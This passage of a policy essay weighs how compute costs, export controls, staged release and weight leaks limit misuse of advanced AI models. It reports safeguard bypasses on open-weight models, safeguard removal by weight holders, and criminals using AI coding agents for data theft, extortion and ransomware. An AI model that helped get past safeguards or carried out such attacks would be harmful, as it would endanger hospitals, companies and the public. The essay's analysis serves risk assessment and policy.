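One server can run about 64 agents, which are copies of the model that each work through a task on their own, at 84 cents per agent per hour. Ten thousand agents would need 157 servers, or 1,256 chips, and cost about $8,500 an hour, or around $810,000 for four days. The real cost is probably higher, because agents also spend computing time reading long documents and earlier steps, and the speed test included little of that work.

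The budget on al-Qaeda's computer allotted $2,000 to $4,000 to unconventional weapons, enough to rent one server for two or three days. The $30 million Aum Shinrikyo reportedly spent on sarin would keep ten thousand AI agents running for nearly five months. Compute therefore again separates rich groups from poor ones, and large companies and governments from both, but it limits how much work a group can do with the model rather than whether it can use the model.

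Supply also limits them. Spheron reports that in one afternoon the rental price of H100s doubled and some types of chip disappeared from its listings. A customer asking for 157 of the newest servers would attract attention, but agents, unlike a large training run, don't need linked servers, so a group could rent from dozens of providers in orders too small to notice.

Older chips are a poor substitute for the newest ones. Spheron cites a deployment of K3 on 32 H100s that cost $70.40 an hour and produced only 14 tokens a second across four requests. That is nearly 200 times as expensive per token as the newer server, though a better setup would narrow the gap. Export controls on the newest chips therefore also make it more expensive to run the largest models, at least for buyers who cannot rent abroad.

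### What non-state users have done

The known cases of violence involving AI models are small. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Neither man belonged to a group, and people had built bombs without AI for more than a century, so it is unclear how much the models helped. Organised groups seem to have used AI mainly for publicity. AP reported in December 2025 that the Islamic State and other militants were experimenting with it, largely to produce propaganda and find recruits.

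Criminals have benefited from access to AI models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another had used Claude to build ransomware, which they seemed unable to write unaided, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. That November the company described a more ambitious hacking campaign that used Claude against about 30 targets, but attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

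The criminals in Anthropic's reports needed only ordinary paid accounts. Anthropic caught them because it could read their traffic, and it could then close their accounts. Criminals who run downloaded weights on their own machines leave no such record, so public cases probably overstate the share of misuse that goes through the big companies.

Tests in 2026 measured the hacking ability of models that can run outside anyone's supervision. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. The older GLM-5.2 was tested on one of AISI's simulated networks, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It usually stalled at around step 11. A full attempt cost about $46, compared with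 $85 for the closed models it roughly matched. The network had no defenders watching it, so a well-guarded company would have been harder to break into. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried as much about the price as about the skill.

Safeguards either train a model to refuse dangerous requests or screen its inputs and outputs. They did little on these models. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only occasionally. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and failed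 against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the AISI and SaferAI results also show weak safeguards. Stronger safeguards would help less than these comparisons imply, because people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

### The controls that remain

Developers of closed models can still decide whom to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Ordinary sign-up checks stop few determined customers, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint show, but collecting answers in bulk is harder to hide than asking a few questions.

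Developers can also release a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks without human help, only to selected defenders of important software. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About four months later, in August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has comparable abilities according to Fasano and colleagues. That gap is shorter than Barry's six to seven months. Part of the difference may come from the starting date, since counting back from his October publication instead of the August release adds about two months. Z.ai had delayed its own release by two weeks so that chosen security companies could test the model. Staged release gives defenders a head start, but its length depends on what competitors do.

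Governments have begun to control models directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

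The withdrawal worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could switch off access. Four days after it began, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which no American order could recall. Anthropic's models were presumably stronger, so the order still denied people some capability, but only for nineteen days. Washington later considered banning open-weight models and decided against it, Mozilla reports. The government's voluntary testing framework also excludes them, according to The Next Web. A ban would have bound American companies more than the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

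In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to strengthen their defences. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

Releasing a model does not remove the need for physical work. A model could give advice on building a bomb but could not supply the fissile material, and the Nth Country Experiment had already shown that beginners could design a bomb using a library. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent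 of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is better evidence of a delay than of a permanent barrier. Hacking does not require this physical work, because the model's output is the attack itself.

### One release is enough

This suggests that a chokepoint keeps groups out only while no holder of the finished product releases or loses it. Even if only a few companies can afford to train a strong AI model, groups can download one if any of those companies gives it away. If governments banned publication and each of ten developers independently had only a 5 percent chance a year of leaking its weights, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would still be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

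The rule is too strict for fissile material. No known theft of HEU has given a group enough for a bomb, and whoever lost the material can tighten security before the next theft. A single loss of model weights, however, is enough to give a group the whole model.

It also treats a release as happening all at once, when the model that leaks is already several months old. If defenders use the better models in that time to repair their software, an attacker with the older one will find fewer flaws to exploit. This works for flaws that can be fixed in a few months, but does little for hospitals that run old equipment or against dangers that can't be fixed.

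The rule also leaves out customers. The men in Las Vegas and Palm Springs and the extortionist in Anthropic's report did not need released or stolen weights, because AI companies sell the use of their models to the public. Securing a model's weights therefore keeps out only the users whom the company can recognise and refuse. No government has offered the public similar access to its plutonium.
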